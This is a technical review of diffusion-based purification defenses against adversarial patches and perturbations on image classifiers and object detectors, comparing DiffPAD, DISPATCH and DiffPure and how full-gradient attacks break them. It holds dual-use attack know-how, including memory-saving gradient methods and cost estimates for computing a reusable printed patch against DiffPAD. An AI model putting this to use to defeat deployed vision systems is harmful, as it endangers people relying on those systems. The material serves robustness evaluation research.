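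DiffPAD repairs images better than the other defenses. Fu and colleagues measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio between each repaired image and its clean original, where a higher value means a closer match. The ratio was 26.4 to 27.5 decibels for DiffPAD and about 23 for Jedi. SAC scored below 20, worse than leaving the patch in place, because it blocks out the patched area without filling it in.

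The ablations show which parts account for the accuracy (in percent):

| Version of DiffPAD | ConvNeXt, AdvP | ConvNeXt, LaVAN | Swin-V2, AdvP | Swin-V2, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored image only, no patch detection | 70.7 | 69.5 | 72.9 | 71.7 |
| Patch detected and masked, no repainting | 80.7 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| Different formula for guiding the restoration | 82.5 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
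| Full DiffPAD | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 81.4 |

Passing the restored image straight to the classifier works worse than JPEG compression, because shrinking the image loses detail everywhere. The restored image is mainly useful for locating the patch. As in DIFFender, locating and masking the patch provides nearly all of the protection. Repainting the masked area raises accuracy by 1.6 to 2.1 points on ConvNeXt. On Swin-V2, it raises accuracy by 0.9 points under AdvP but lowers it by 0.7 points under LaVAN. Fu and colleagues also say the randomness of the extra diffusion steps helps against adaptive attacks, but these results don't test that claim because the attacks weren't designed to counter the defense.

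For faces, DiffPAD keeps the same settings but uses a diffusion model trained on face photographs. In the paper's examples, the defense restored a face-recognition network's correct answer with high confidence after a GDPA attack, and two separate runs gave the same outcome. The paper reports no accuracy over a larger set of faces, so the examples show that the method can transfer but not how often it succeeds.

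### DISPATCH regenerates everything, then decides what to keep

An object detector draws labeled boxes around the objects in a picture, so a patch can hide a real object or create a false one. *DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen et al., 2025) addresses both attacks without assuming how many patches there are or what shape they have.

DISPATCH resizes the image to 512×512 pixels and divides it into a checkerboard of 32×32 cells, each 16 pixels wide. An inpainting model repaints all the white cells, using the black ones as context. In a parallel pass, it repaints the black cells, using the white ones as context. If I is the input, m_0 and m_1 are the two opposite masks and Ĩ_0 and Ĩ_1 are the results, the fully regenerated image is

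Ĩ = m_0 ⊙ Ĩ_0 + m_1 ⊙ Ĩ_1

The cell size is a compromise. With cells twice as wide, the model can paint over small objects, and in one example it damaged a person's head and feet. With cells half as wide, each hole has too little useful context around it, a checkerboard pattern appears, and accuracy falls sharply even on clean images.

To decide what to replace, DISPATCH calculates the distance between the old and new colours at every pixel and smooths the resulting map. It then sorts the pixels into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that places each value with the nearer of two group averages. The pixels in the group with the larger average change count as adversarial. If 𝒜 is 1 at those pixels and 0 elsewhere, the output is

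Î = 𝒜 ⊙ Ĩ + (1 − 𝒜) ⊙ I

For single numbers such as these distances, k-means sets a threshold halfway between the averages of the two groups. The threshold adapts to each image, so nobody has to tune it. But k-means produces two groups even when there is no patch, and DISPATCH has no equivalent of DiffPAD's rule for clean images, so it will replace part of every image.

Ma and colleagues argue that such mistakes don't degrade the image, because the replacement is a realistic version of the same content. Their detection results mostly support this. Averaged over three detectors, mean average precision on clean images rose from 0.939 to 0.951. This measure combines missed objects and false alarms into a score from 0 to 1, and here it accepts a box that overlaps the true one by at least half. They suggest the score rose because regeneration makes pictures more like the COCO photographs on which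 both the diffusion model and the detectors were trained. Average recall, the share of real objects found at several degrees of overlap, fell slightly, from 0.718 to 0.705.

The checkerboard can also preserve a patch's pattern. On a person 300 pixels tall, a patch in these tests would be about 65 pixels high, or four cells. While the model repaints half of the patch's cells, the other half remain visible as context, so it may continue the pattern instead of replacing it with clothing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that patch-like patterns can remain in the output, though in a form that no longer deceives the detector. DISPATCH thus relies more than DiffPAD on patches losing their effect when altered, because DiffPAD hides the whole estimated square before repainting.

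### DISPATCH's results when the attacker ignores it

Ma and colleagues tested hiding attacks by putting patches on every person in the 288 test images of INRIA-Person, a standard set of pedestrian photographs. They tested creating attacks on APRICOT, a set of 873 photographs of real printed patches, where an attack succeeds if the detector finds a false object that overlaps the patch. The table compares DISPATCH with NutNet, which uses an autoencoder to find unfamiliar blocks, and PAD, which looks for regions that don't fit the rest of the scene. All figures are averages over three detectors.

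| Measure | No defense | NutNet | PAD | DISPATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision under hiding attacks (higher is better) | 0.686 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.893 |
| Recall under hiding attacks (higher is better) | 0.627 | 0.658 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| Success of attacks creating any false object (lower is better) | 42.4% | 25.0% | 33.8% | 24.8% |
| Success of attacks creating a chosen object (lower is better) | 8.2% | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

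DISPATCH is the most consistent of the three, although detectors find slightly more of the hidden people with PAD, and NutNet is about as good at preventing false objects. With DISPATCH, about a quarter of the APRICOT photographs still produced a false object, even though those patches weren't designed to evade it. Among hiding attacks, DISPATCH did worst against a texture that imitates clothing and covers more of the body. On that attack, the detector Faster R-CNN scored 0.818 with DISPATCH and 0.888 with PAD.

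In a physical test, a person wore a printed patch 12 inches square. The researchers examined 600 video frames and counted the person as hidden if the detector produced no well-placed box with a confidence above 0.9. With YOLOv3, the attack's success rate fell from 80–100% to 17–26%, depending on the lighting. The confidence threshold is high, so in ordinary use the detector would still have drawn a box around some of the people counted as hidden.

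DISPATCH takes 0.32 seconds per image on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, including 0.28 seconds for regeneration, while PAD takes over a minute. Ma and colleagues consider DISPATCH suitable for analysing recorded surveillance video but acknowledge that the delay could be a problem for self-driving cars.

It is fast because each inpainting pass uses only five denoising steps. Using 50 steps took ten times as long and gave a precision of 0.901 under one patch attack, compared with 0.903 for five steps. Ma and colleagues suggest that a rougher reconstruction differs more from the patch, which makes the patch easier to find. When they replaced the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder, which fills in missing parts of an image without gradual denoising, precision fell by only 1% in a small test. Neither a long denoising process nor diffusion itself seems essential against patches made without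 regard to the defense. The comparison lacks a simple baseline such as JPEG compression, which would show how much of the benefit comes simply from disturbing the pixels.

### Other ways of using the diffusion model

At least two earlier defenses for object detection used diffusion models, although Ma and colleagues call DISPATCH the first. *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness* (2024) used conventional image segmentation to find the patch and a latent diffusion model to restore what it covered. Because the diffusion model doesn't help find the patch, any patch that the segmentation misses also gets past the defense. Wei and colleagues had also adapted DIFFender to pedestrian detectors.

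*Diffbias*, published in May 2026, locates patches by following the denoising process itself, whereas DiffPAD and DISPATCH compare the input with a finished reconstruction. It assigns each part of the image an "energy" that combines a kinetic and a potential term, and treats unusual values as signs of a patch. To help suppress background noise, it also checks whether the anomaly persists across widely spaced denoising steps. The same diffusion model then repaints the area. *Diffbias* reports leading results on INRIA, COCO and APRICOT with no loss of accuracy on clean images.

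*From Adversity to Advantage* (2026) aims to improve on the original image as well as repair it. Its latent diffusion model restores the patched regions, and the detectors YOLOv5 and YOLOv7 then gain about 27% in confidence, which makes them more confident than on the clean images. Higher confidence is a doubtful measure of a defense's success because it doesn't show that the restored region is faithful to the original scene. A diffusion model tends to generate typical examples of what it has learned, and a detector may be more confident about a typical pedestrian than about the real one.

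## Why is it expensive to compute gradients through a diffusion defense?

A full-gradient attack backpropagates the classifier's loss through every step of the defense to the input image. Because a diffusion defense runs a large network tens or hundreds of times per image, this takes a lot of memory, and the gradient can become unstable. The defense's random noise also makes the gradient different on every run. Researchers have found ways around the memory limit, but these either reduce accuracy or take more computing time. Averaging gradients over several runs to reduce the noise multiplies the computing time further.

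### Memory

Write one denoising step as x_{t−1} = f_t(x_t). By the chain rule, the gradient moves back one step like this:

∂L/∂x_t = ∂L/∂x_{t−1} · ∂f_t/∂x_t

The last factor depends on the network's activations (the outputs of all its layers) at that step. Backpropagation works backward from the finished image, so it uses the first step's activations last. Ordinary backpropagation therefore stores every step's activations until it has used them, and memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps.

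Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 GB of memory on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32×32 pixels. On ImageNet, they could fit at most ten network calls. DiffPure uses 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and 150 on ImageNet.

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, found that memory use for a batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images rose from 14.5 GB for five steps to 38.8 GB for 20, an increase of about 0.1 GB per image per step. Each image takes up only about 12 kilobytes, so the activations of one step need roughly 8,000 times as much space as the image.

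Larger images need much more memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports up to 25 GB for five steps with a 2 GB diffusion model for 256×256 images, or about 4.6 GB per step after subtracting the model's 2 GB. DiffPAD works at this size and makes 40 network calls. At the same rate, ordinary backpropagation through all of them would take around 185 GB, more than two 80 GB GPUs can hold.

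### Depth

Each of DiffPure's steps passes through a network with tens of layers, so the whole chain has thousands of layers. If every step shrank the gradient by 10%, it would be less than a thirty-thousandth of its original size after 100 steps, while 10% growth per step would make it almost 14,000 times its original size.

PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so shrinking the whole gradient uniformly would do little harm unless the numbers became too small for the computer to represent. A more serious problem is that the output of a long chain can vary so sharply with the input that the gradient is valid only for tiny changes, and an attack step of ordinary size then overshoots.

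Kang, Song and Li add a second term to the attack's objective to guide it at intermediate steps. At several noise levels, their attack compares the partly denoised image with the image at the same noise level from when noise was being added, and tries to increase the difference between them. Images from early in the denoising have passed through only a few network calls, so their gradients take a shorter path back to the input. They acknowledge that the gradient of the classifier's loss must still pass through the whole chain and remains as unstable as before.

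Depth seems manageable in chains of moderate length. Lee and Kim backpropagated through 20 steps without that extra term and produced much stronger attacks than those in earlier evaluations. DiffPAD also uses 20 steps in each of its two stages.

### Noise

Averaging the gradient over several runs with EOT reduces its noise, but halving the random error takes four times as many runs, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The attacker can do the runs one after another and keep only a running total, so EOT takes more time but doesn't have to use more memory.

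Nie and colleagues found that their attacks on DiffPure stopped improving beyond 5 runs for small changes to every pixel and beyond 20 for attacks that distort the image's geometry. They used 20 throughout. Lee and Kim also used 20, as did Kang, Song and Li. The evidence for this choice is weak, because Nie and colleagues tested it with gradients that later proved inaccurate. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) also argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging over all runs can itself make an attack ineffective, in which case more runs wouldn't help.

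### Avoiding the calculation with BPDA

If BPDA treats the defense as the identity function in the backward pass, the attacker doesn't need to compute gradients through the defense, so the memory and depth of that computation no longer matter. The attacker may still want to average gradients over several runs.

How well BPDA works depends on how much the defense changes the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared several defenses on clean images and found that blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, while diffusion purifiers noticeably alter its structure. It gives this as the reason BPDA is much less effective against diffusion purification.

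Yet BPDA reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.5% under AdvP patches. The two findings are compatible if BPDA works wherever the defense leaves the attacked pixels roughly intact, as DiffPure does with a patch at low noise levels. DIFFender and DiffPAD completely replace a patch when they find it, so the identity approximates these defenses well on the background but poorly on the pixels the attacker controls. A better approximation might exist, but none is obvious, so the full gradient is the more reliable test.

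### The adjoint method

Nie and colleagues were the first to try computing full gradients through DiffPure, and they used the adjoint method to save memory. The method treats denoising as a continuous process described by a stochastic differential equation, which gives the image's rate of change plus a random disturbance. The gradient has its own related equation. A numerical solver starts from the purified image and its gradient and works back towards the noised image, reconstructing the path as it goes. Because the solver doesn't store the path, its memory use stays constant however many steps it takes, but the method doesn't save time.

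The method makes the gradient less accurate because the reconstructed path differs slightly from the one the defense took. Nie and colleagues tested the method on a one-dimensional example with a known answer and found that the error fell steadily as they made the steps smaller, but the example contains no neural network. They also found that DiffPure's robust accuracy barely changed when they cut the step size from 0.001 to 0.0001, but that may only mean the attack was equally weak at both settings.

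Lee and Kim ran a more direct test on a version of DiffPure that adds no noise during denoising and uses ten steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation. Attacks with the exact gradient left only about half as many images correctly classified as attacks with the adjoint gradient. The adjoint method is also poorly suited to many patch defenses because it requires a continuous equation. DiffPAD, for example, takes 20 large steps and corrects the image at each one.

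### A shorter surrogate chain

Lee and Kim differentiated through a shorter chain that removes the same total amount of noise. For DiffPure on CIFAR-10, they made each step five times as long, which cut the chain from 100 steps to 20, few enough to fit in memory. They used the short chain only to compute gradients and tested the finished images on the full defense. A short chain that gives poor gradients can therefore make the defense look stronger than it is, but cannot make it look weaker.

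The surrogate attack computes the exact gradient of the surrogate, which differs from the gradient of the real defense. With only four steps, the attack lost more than half of its advantage over the adjoint method. But on the version of DiffPure that adds no noise during denoising, four steps worked almost as well as the exact gradient through all ten. Lee and Kim also designed a defense that purifies each image eight times in a row, with 470 network calls in all. Against it, a surrogate with seven calls did as well as one with 20. Neither could be compared with the exact gradient, so both attacks may have been far weaker than the strongest possible. *ADBM* (2024) judged the published surrogate attack on DiffPure insufficient because it doesn't compute the full gradient.

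### Checkpointing and segment-wise backpropagation

Gradient checkpointing, which people also use to train large networks, gives the exact gradient and pays for the saved memory with extra computation. It relies on the difference in size between an image and the activations that produced it. Consider a chain of four denoising steps:

x_4 → x_3 → x_2 → x_1 → x_0

The attacker first runs the whole chain, saving only the images x_4 to x_1 and discarding the activations. Backpropagating through the classifier then gives the gradient at x_0. To move the gradient back one step, the attacker repeats the step from x_1 to x_0 and keeps its activations. The attacker uses them to compute the gradient at x_1, then frees the memory. The same procedure takes the gradient back to x_2, x_3 and x_4. The attacker can also save fewer images and repeat several steps at a time.

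| Method | Images saved | Forward network calls | Backward network calls | Most calls with activations in memory at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Save x_4 and x_2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Save every step's input | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The repeated steps must use the same random noise as the original ones. Otherwise the attacker combines parts of two different runs and gets a gradient that is correct for neither. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) attributes part of purification's apparent robustness to inaccurate gradients.

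The table's last row shows DiffAttack's segment-wise backpropagation, which Kang, Song and Li describe as the first use of memory-efficient backpropagation against diffusion purification. For 16 CIFAR-10 images and 20 steps, it reduced memory use from 38.8 GB to 2.8 GB. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory at 30 steps on a 49 GB processor, while the segment-wise method reached 1,000 steps with 3.9 GB.

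They report almost no slowdown, with each gradient taking 1.82 seconds at 20 steps, compared with 1.80 for ordinary backpropagation. They explain that a backward pass takes much longer than the additional forward pass. But an extra forward pass should still add more than 1%, so something else may have slowed the ordinary method, or the timing may leave out part of the work. It is safer to allow time for the extra pass.

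At 1,000 steps, one gradient for the 16 images took 85.8 seconds. An attack with 100 iterations and 20 EOT samples needs 2,000 such gradients, or about 48 hours. Attacking 512 images this way would take 64 days on one processor. Checkpointing makes the attack possible on ordinary hardware, but the running time remains an obstacle.

### What a full-gradient attack on DiffPAD would cost

Fu and colleagues report that DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds per image, and they used 100 iterations in their BPDA attack. With 20 EOT samples per iteration, a full-gradient attack of the same length would run the defense 2,000 times. The forward passes alone would take about 1.4 hours per image, or roughly 700 GPU-hours for the 512 images in their adaptive test.

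Checkpointing adds a second forward pass, and a common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one. Computing gradients therefore takes four times as long as running the forward pass alone, which comes to 5.4 hours per image and 2,800 GPU-hours for the test. The test would take 29 days on the four Nvidia A100 processors that Fu and colleagues used, and would cost about $5,600 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

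The same arithmetic applies to DiffPure, DISPATCH and *DBLP* (2025), a purification method that compresses the denoising process. The DBLP time is for ImageNet images.

| Defense | Seconds per image | Attack on one image (GPU-hours) | Attack on 512 images (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, as timed by Fu and colleagues | 8.59 | 19 | 9,800 |
| DiffPAD | 2.45 | 5.4 | 2,800 |
| DISPATCH | 0.32 | 0.7 | 360 |
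| DBLP | 0.2 | 0.4 | 230 |

These figures are rough. They depend on the published times referring to one image on one processor, which Fu and colleagues don't specify, and they leave out the classifier, which needs little computation by comparison. The fourfold factor may be too high, because the rule of thumb comes from training, where the backward pass also computes gradients for the network's weights. An attacker needs only the gradient with respect to the image, so threefold may be closer. The estimate for DiffPAD also depends on the attacker having replaced the defense's threshold and sliding window with something differentiable, a problem that more computing power doesn't solve.

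Batching can considerably reduce the computing time per image when the images are small. Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on single images and found that each step took about 0.11 seconds on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although the ImageNet images had 64 times as many pixels. The networks differ, but the similar times suggest that a single small image leaves most of the processor idle. Processing 16 at once then takes little longer than processing one. At 256×256 pixels, each image keeps the processor busier, so batching helps less. Memory also limits the batch size. At 4.6 GB per network call, an 80 GB processor could hold about 16 checkpointed runs at a time.

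Lee and Kim report that one CIFAR-10 experiment with 30 network calls, 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples took almost ten days on an A100, or about 240 GPU-hours. CIFAR-10 images are far smaller than DiffPAD's.

A better attack can also need fewer iterations. Wang and colleagues report that DiffHammer is effective within 10 to 30 iterations. If an attack on DiffPAD could match that with the same GPU time per iteration, attacking 512 images would take between 280 and 840 GPU-hours instead of 2,800.

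### When the cost protects anyone

The amount of computation required has made the published evaluations weaker. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on 512 images per dataset because attacking more would have taken too long. At that sample size, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Lee and Kim used 200 attack iterations on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, where they also had to compute gradients from the shortest chains. A defense can therefore score better on large images partly because its evaluators lacked the compute to attack it as thoroughly.

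The expense of computing gradients doesn't make the defense itself more robust, because a damaging patch, if one exists, works however long it took to find. An evaluator needs hundreds of attacks to estimate an accuracy, but an attacker may need only one, which takes 5.4 GPU-hours and costs about $11 in the estimate above.

The computation required can deter an attacker who has to start again for every input and gains little from each success. It can also rule out attacks that must be ready within seconds, such as those on live video that the attacker alters frame by frame. But an attacker can compute a printed patch in advance and use it many times. The 20 runs in each iteration can cover 20 different scenes, so one average accounts for both the defense's noise and the changing surroundings. With 1,000 iterations, computing such a patch against DiffPAD would take about 54 GPU-hours.

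A defender could increase the compute needed to make a patch by adding denoising steps, but would have to run those steps on every image. Running DiffPAD on one camera frame per second already takes about 59 GPU-hours a day, more than the attacker would need in total to make the patch.

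## What did full-gradient attacks show about diffusion purification?

Attacks with better gradients showed that diffusion purification was much less robust than it had seemed. Nie and colleagues had reported that DiffPure kept about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Three later studies measured between 45% and 51%, depending on the attack and the classifier. All of them tested small changes to every pixel, the kind of attack DiffPure was built to remove.

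### Lee and Kim's re-evaluation

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Their main classifier was WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network. They ran PGD for 200 iterations and averaged each gradient over 20 runs of the defense. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used gradients from a shorter surrogate chain.

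Some purifiers previously tested only against BPDA lost even more. GDMP, which purifies each image four times and steers the denoising towards the input, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. ADP, an older purifier based on a similar generative model, fell from 66.91% to 33.48%. ADP takes at most eight steps, few enough for ordinary backpropagation, so memory limits did not require BPDA. DISCO, which predicts clean pixel values without a diffusion model, fell from 47.18% to zero. The BPDA attacks ran for 100 iterations instead of 200, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

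The results depended on the attack as well as the gradient. AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, is a standard test for adversarially trained classifiers. Using surrogate gradients, it left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD did. PGD again had twice as many iterations, so the comparison isn't quite even. But Lee and Kim found that the gap between the two attacks widened as the defense added more noise, which suggests that AutoAttack works poorly against randomized defenses.

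### Steering the denoising towards the input

GDMP's steering, called guidance, is meant to preserve the content of the image. At each denoising step it shifts the mean of the next image, μ, to

μ − s · Σ · ∇D(x_t, x_adv,t)

Here D measures the difference between the partly denoised image x_t and x_adv,t, a copy of the input with the same amount of noise. The guidance strength is s, and Σ is the variance of the step. Lee and Kim compared GDMP without guidance, with mean squared error as D, and with SSIM as D. SSIM measures how similar two images are in structure. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

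| Guidance | No attack | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.70 | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| Mean squared error | 89.96 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| SSIM | 93.75 | 74.02 | 6.88 |

SSIM guidance raised clean accuracy by 6 points but lowered robust accuracy by almost 32, probably because the input contains the attacker's perturbation and pulling the result towards the input brings some of it back. This drop did not show up under BPDA, where the three scores differ by less than 2 points. A designer who relied on those scores would have chosen guidance, because it improves clean accuracy and seems to have little effect on robustness.

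*ADBM* later found the same pattern with exact gradients and a larger classifier. Under attack, a guided version of DiffPure kept 22.07% accuracy, and an unguided version kept 42.2%.

Guidance also complicates the attacker's calculation, because the defense computes its own gradient at every step and the attacker has to differentiate through it. *TARO* (2026), which deals with purifiers that run this kind of optimization, warns that an attack isn't truly white-box if it treats the inner gradient as a constant, because it leaves out second derivatives. This shortcut would normally make a guided purifier look stronger than it is, so it can't explain the low scores in the table.

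### How purification compares with adversarial training

The main alternative to purification is adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images. Lee and Kim compared DiffPure with an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10. Under AutoAttack, the two scored about the same, with 63.60% for DiffPure and 63.38% for the adversarially trained network. Under PGD, DiffPure fell to 46.84%, while the adversarially trained network scored 66.01%. If each defense is judged by the attack that hurt it more, DiffPure trails by 16.5 points.

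Nie and colleagues, using adjoint gradients, found that combining adversarial training with diffusion purification improved robustness, but Lee and Kim found the opposite. One adversarially trained classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.03% on its own, 58.24% behind a purifier with a noise level of 0.1, and 52.97% at 0.2. The purifier took only five denoising steps in this test, so some of the loss may come from poorer images. Even so, the purifier may help an attacker who can differentiate through it.

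On ImageNet, purification seemed to hold up better. With a ResNet-50 classifier and perturbations limited to 4/255, DiffPure kept 38.71% accuracy under attack, about the same as the best of three adversarially trained networks at 39.11%. It was also more accurate on clean images, at 71.48% compared with 63.86%. But the attack ran for only 20 iterations, and a later attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to well below 39%.

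The ranking also depends on which changes the attacker may make. *ADBM* tested networks trained against small changes to every pixel. They kept 64% to 71% under that attack, but only 8% to 12% when the limit applied to the sum of all changes, which permits large changes to a few pixels. A five-step version of DiffPure kept 42.2% and 44.3% under the same two attacks. Purification is weaker than the trained networks against the attack they were trained on, but its robustness depends less on knowing the attack in advance.

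### DiffAttack's loss on intermediate steps

Kang, Song and Li had their attack maximise the classifier's loss, L_cls, together with their extra term for intermediate steps, L_dev:

L = L_cls + λ · L_dev

L_dev is the average distance between the noised and the partly denoised images at matching noise levels, and λ is its weight. Increasing L_dev moves the reconstruction away from the input but doesn't favour any wrong class, so the attack still needs L_cls to cross the classifier's decision boundary.

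They ran the attack for 100 iterations with 20 EOT samples on 512 images from each dataset, and averaged the results over three random seeds. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with WideResNet-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.88% at 8/255, compared with 70.64% under the adjoint attack, and 71.88% at 4/255, compared with 82.81%. They also attacked a purifier built on the stepwise diffusion model of Ho and colleagues, to which the adjoint method doesn't apply. Its robust accuracy was 54.69%, compared with 75.00% under BPDA.

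The ImageNet results change the comparison with adversarial training. At 4/255, DiffPure with ResNet-50 kept 28.13% accuracy, about 11 points below the best adversarially trained network in Lee and Kim's comparison. The adjoint attack had left 40.93%, and Lee and Kim's attack lowered that only to 38.71%. Their short surrogate chain and 20 iterations evidently made the attack weak on large images. Their own purifier scored 42.15% on ImageNet under the same attack, so that figure is also suspect.

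The extra term's contribution is less clear. Robust accuracy was 46.88% when the term's weight, λ, was 1, but 54.69% with λ = 0.1 and 53.12% with λ = 10. Yet Lee and Kim reached 46.84% on the same classifier without any such term, using twice as many iterations and less accurate gradients. The term may speed up the attack, but an attacker doesn't need it to reduce robust accuracy to about 47%.

Kang, Song and Li also offer a theorem meant to show that a large L_dev implies large errors in the diffusion model's estimates. It sets an upper bound on the total variation distance between two distributions. One part of the bound grows with M, the greatest length of the gradient of the images' log-density. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so M must be at least about √3072 / 0.32, or 170. Over the whole process, that part alone comes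 to about 80. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound rules nothing out, and the only support for the extra term is experimental.

### Exact gradients with enough samples

*ADBM* attacked DiffPure using plain PGD with exact gradients computed through checkpointing, 200 iterations and 20 EOT samples. It used 512 CIFAR-10 images, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and the larger classifier WideResNet-70-16, and repeated the attack three times. DiffPure's robust accuracy was 45.83%, with a standard deviation of 1.27 percentage points. For the same classifier, Nie and colleagues had reported 71.29%, and Lee and Kim 51.13%.

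Lee and Kim used the same numbers of iterations and samples, so the 5-point difference from their result probably comes from replacing the surrogate gradient with the exact one. But exact gradients aren't sufficient by themselves. An earlier attack that computed them with checkpointing did worse than Lee and Kim's approximate gradients, leaving 53.52% robust accuracy. *ADBM* attributes this to too few iterations or EOT samples.

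The table collects the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with 20 EOT samples. It shows robust accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Gradients | Iterations | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA | identity | 100 | 81.45 | – |
| AutoAttack | adjoint | 100 | 70.64 | 71.29 |
| AutoAttack | surrogate chain | 100 | 63.60 | 66.06 |
| PGD | surrogate chain | 200 | 46.84 | 51.13 |
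| Attack with the intermediate-step term | exact | 100 | 46.88 | 45.31 |
| PGD | exact | 200 | – | 45.83 |

With 512 images, differences of a point or two mean little. The results of the two exact-gradient attacks are therefore consistent on the larger classifier, although the attacks use different objectives and numbers of iterations.

### More noise helps, more steps hardly do

*ADBM* also varied the number of denoising steps while keeping the noise level at 0.1. It first used DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising. More steps did not make the defense more robust. Robust accuracy was 41.21% with 100 steps, 41.02% with ten, 42.16% with five, 41.02% with two and 41.41% with one. Attacking the 100-step version takes 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 forward network calls per image, a hundred times as many as the 4,000 needed for the one-step version.

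With the original sampler, which adds fresh noise at every step, shortening the chain from 100 steps to five lowered robust accuracy from 45.83% to 31.25%. But clean accuracy also fell, from 90.49% to 68.75%, so poorer images account for much of the loss. At 100 steps, this sampler's robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher than DDIM's, and its clean accuracy was 3 points lower. Randomness during denoising may therefore add a little protection.

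The noise level had a clearer effect. With five DDIM steps, raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. Kang, Song and Li found that DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 12.46% with 50 steps to 28.13% with 150, then slipped to 26.83% with 200. They suggest that gradients are easier to compute through a short process. But more steps also meant more noise in their test, and *ADBM*'s results suggest that the noise was the cause.

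### Why BPDA is weak against diffusion purifiers

If g is the purifier and L the classifier's loss, the gradient that the attacker wants is

∇_x L(g(x)) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇L(g(x))

The matrix J_g describes how each output value of the purifier responds to each input value. The simplest form of BPDA replaces it with the identity matrix, as if changing an input pixel changed only the same output pixel, by the same amount. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which introduces a purifier called SSNI and tests it with BPDA, acknowledges that this substitution ignores the purifier's effect on the gradients.

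*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* measured how much this reduces the attack's success. The test used 500 ImageNet-style photographs, ResNet-50, a perturbation limit of 4/255, 40 iterations and 5 EOT samples. The researchers ran two attacks on the same stand-in purifier, a diffusion model with three denoising steps. One attack used BPDA, and the other backpropagated through the stand-in. They then tested the resulting images on other defenses. The table gives the percentage of images that each defense misclassified.

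| Defense | BPDA | Gradients through the stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 77.6 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 54.2 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 63.6 |
| SSNI | 64.0 | 91.2 |

DiffPure misclassified 4.8% of these photographs without any attack. BPDA raised that error rate by only 11 points, while the attack using gradients through the stand-in raised it by almost 59. Both attacks took a little over two minutes per image, so BPDA saved little time.

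*Shared Vulnerabilities* attributes the difference to the visible changes that diffusion purifiers make even to clean images, but that evidence is indirect because BPDA depends on how the output responds to changes in the input. A defense that brightened every pixel by a fixed amount would also alter the image, yet its Jacobian J_g would be exactly the identity.

A more direct experiment in the same paper added random changes of plus or minus 16/255 to each input value and averaged the purifier's output over ten runs. At many locations, the output moved in the same direction whether the input value had gone up or down. An identity function's output would have followed the sign of the change. At such locations, BPDA keeps pushing a pixel in one direction even though the purifier's output moves the same way regardless.

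BPDA fails more against some diffusion purifiers than others, as the result for SSNI shows. SSNI adapts the amount of noise to each image. If it adds little noise to many images, its output may stay closer to the input, which would make the identity a better approximation of the purifier.

The same experiment also bears on attackers who know the classifier but not the exact purifier. The attack that produced the images in the table backpropagated through the same classifier but never used DiffPure, yet the images succeeded against DiffPure 63.6% of the time. By contrast, DiffPure kept 82.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Kang, Song and Li tried Square Attack, which searches for a harmful perturbation using only the model's outputs.

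Recent evaluations still use different gradients. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses identity BPDA with EOT. *NADD* (2026) purifies images in 38 steps, few enough to compute full gradients. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purifiers as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks when the gradients are accurate. Robust accuracy measured with identity BPDA is best read as an upper limit, and the DiffPure results suggest the true accuracy can be more than 30 points lower.

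### The accuracy that remained

DiffPure kept about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even under attacks with exact gradients. *ADBM* measured 45.64% after doubling the EOT samples to 40 and 46.16% after doubling the iterations to 400, so this attack had evidently stopped improving. An attack with a different objective might still succeed on some of the remaining images, and *DiffBreak* later disputed how much of this robustness is real.

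An attack that has converged on one purifier may not have converged on another. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked purifiers that protect AI agents reading web pages, using exact gradients through the diffusion model. Extending the attack to 180 iterations and adding a restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15. That check covered only 20 pages, but it shows that an attack with exact gradients can still stop too early.

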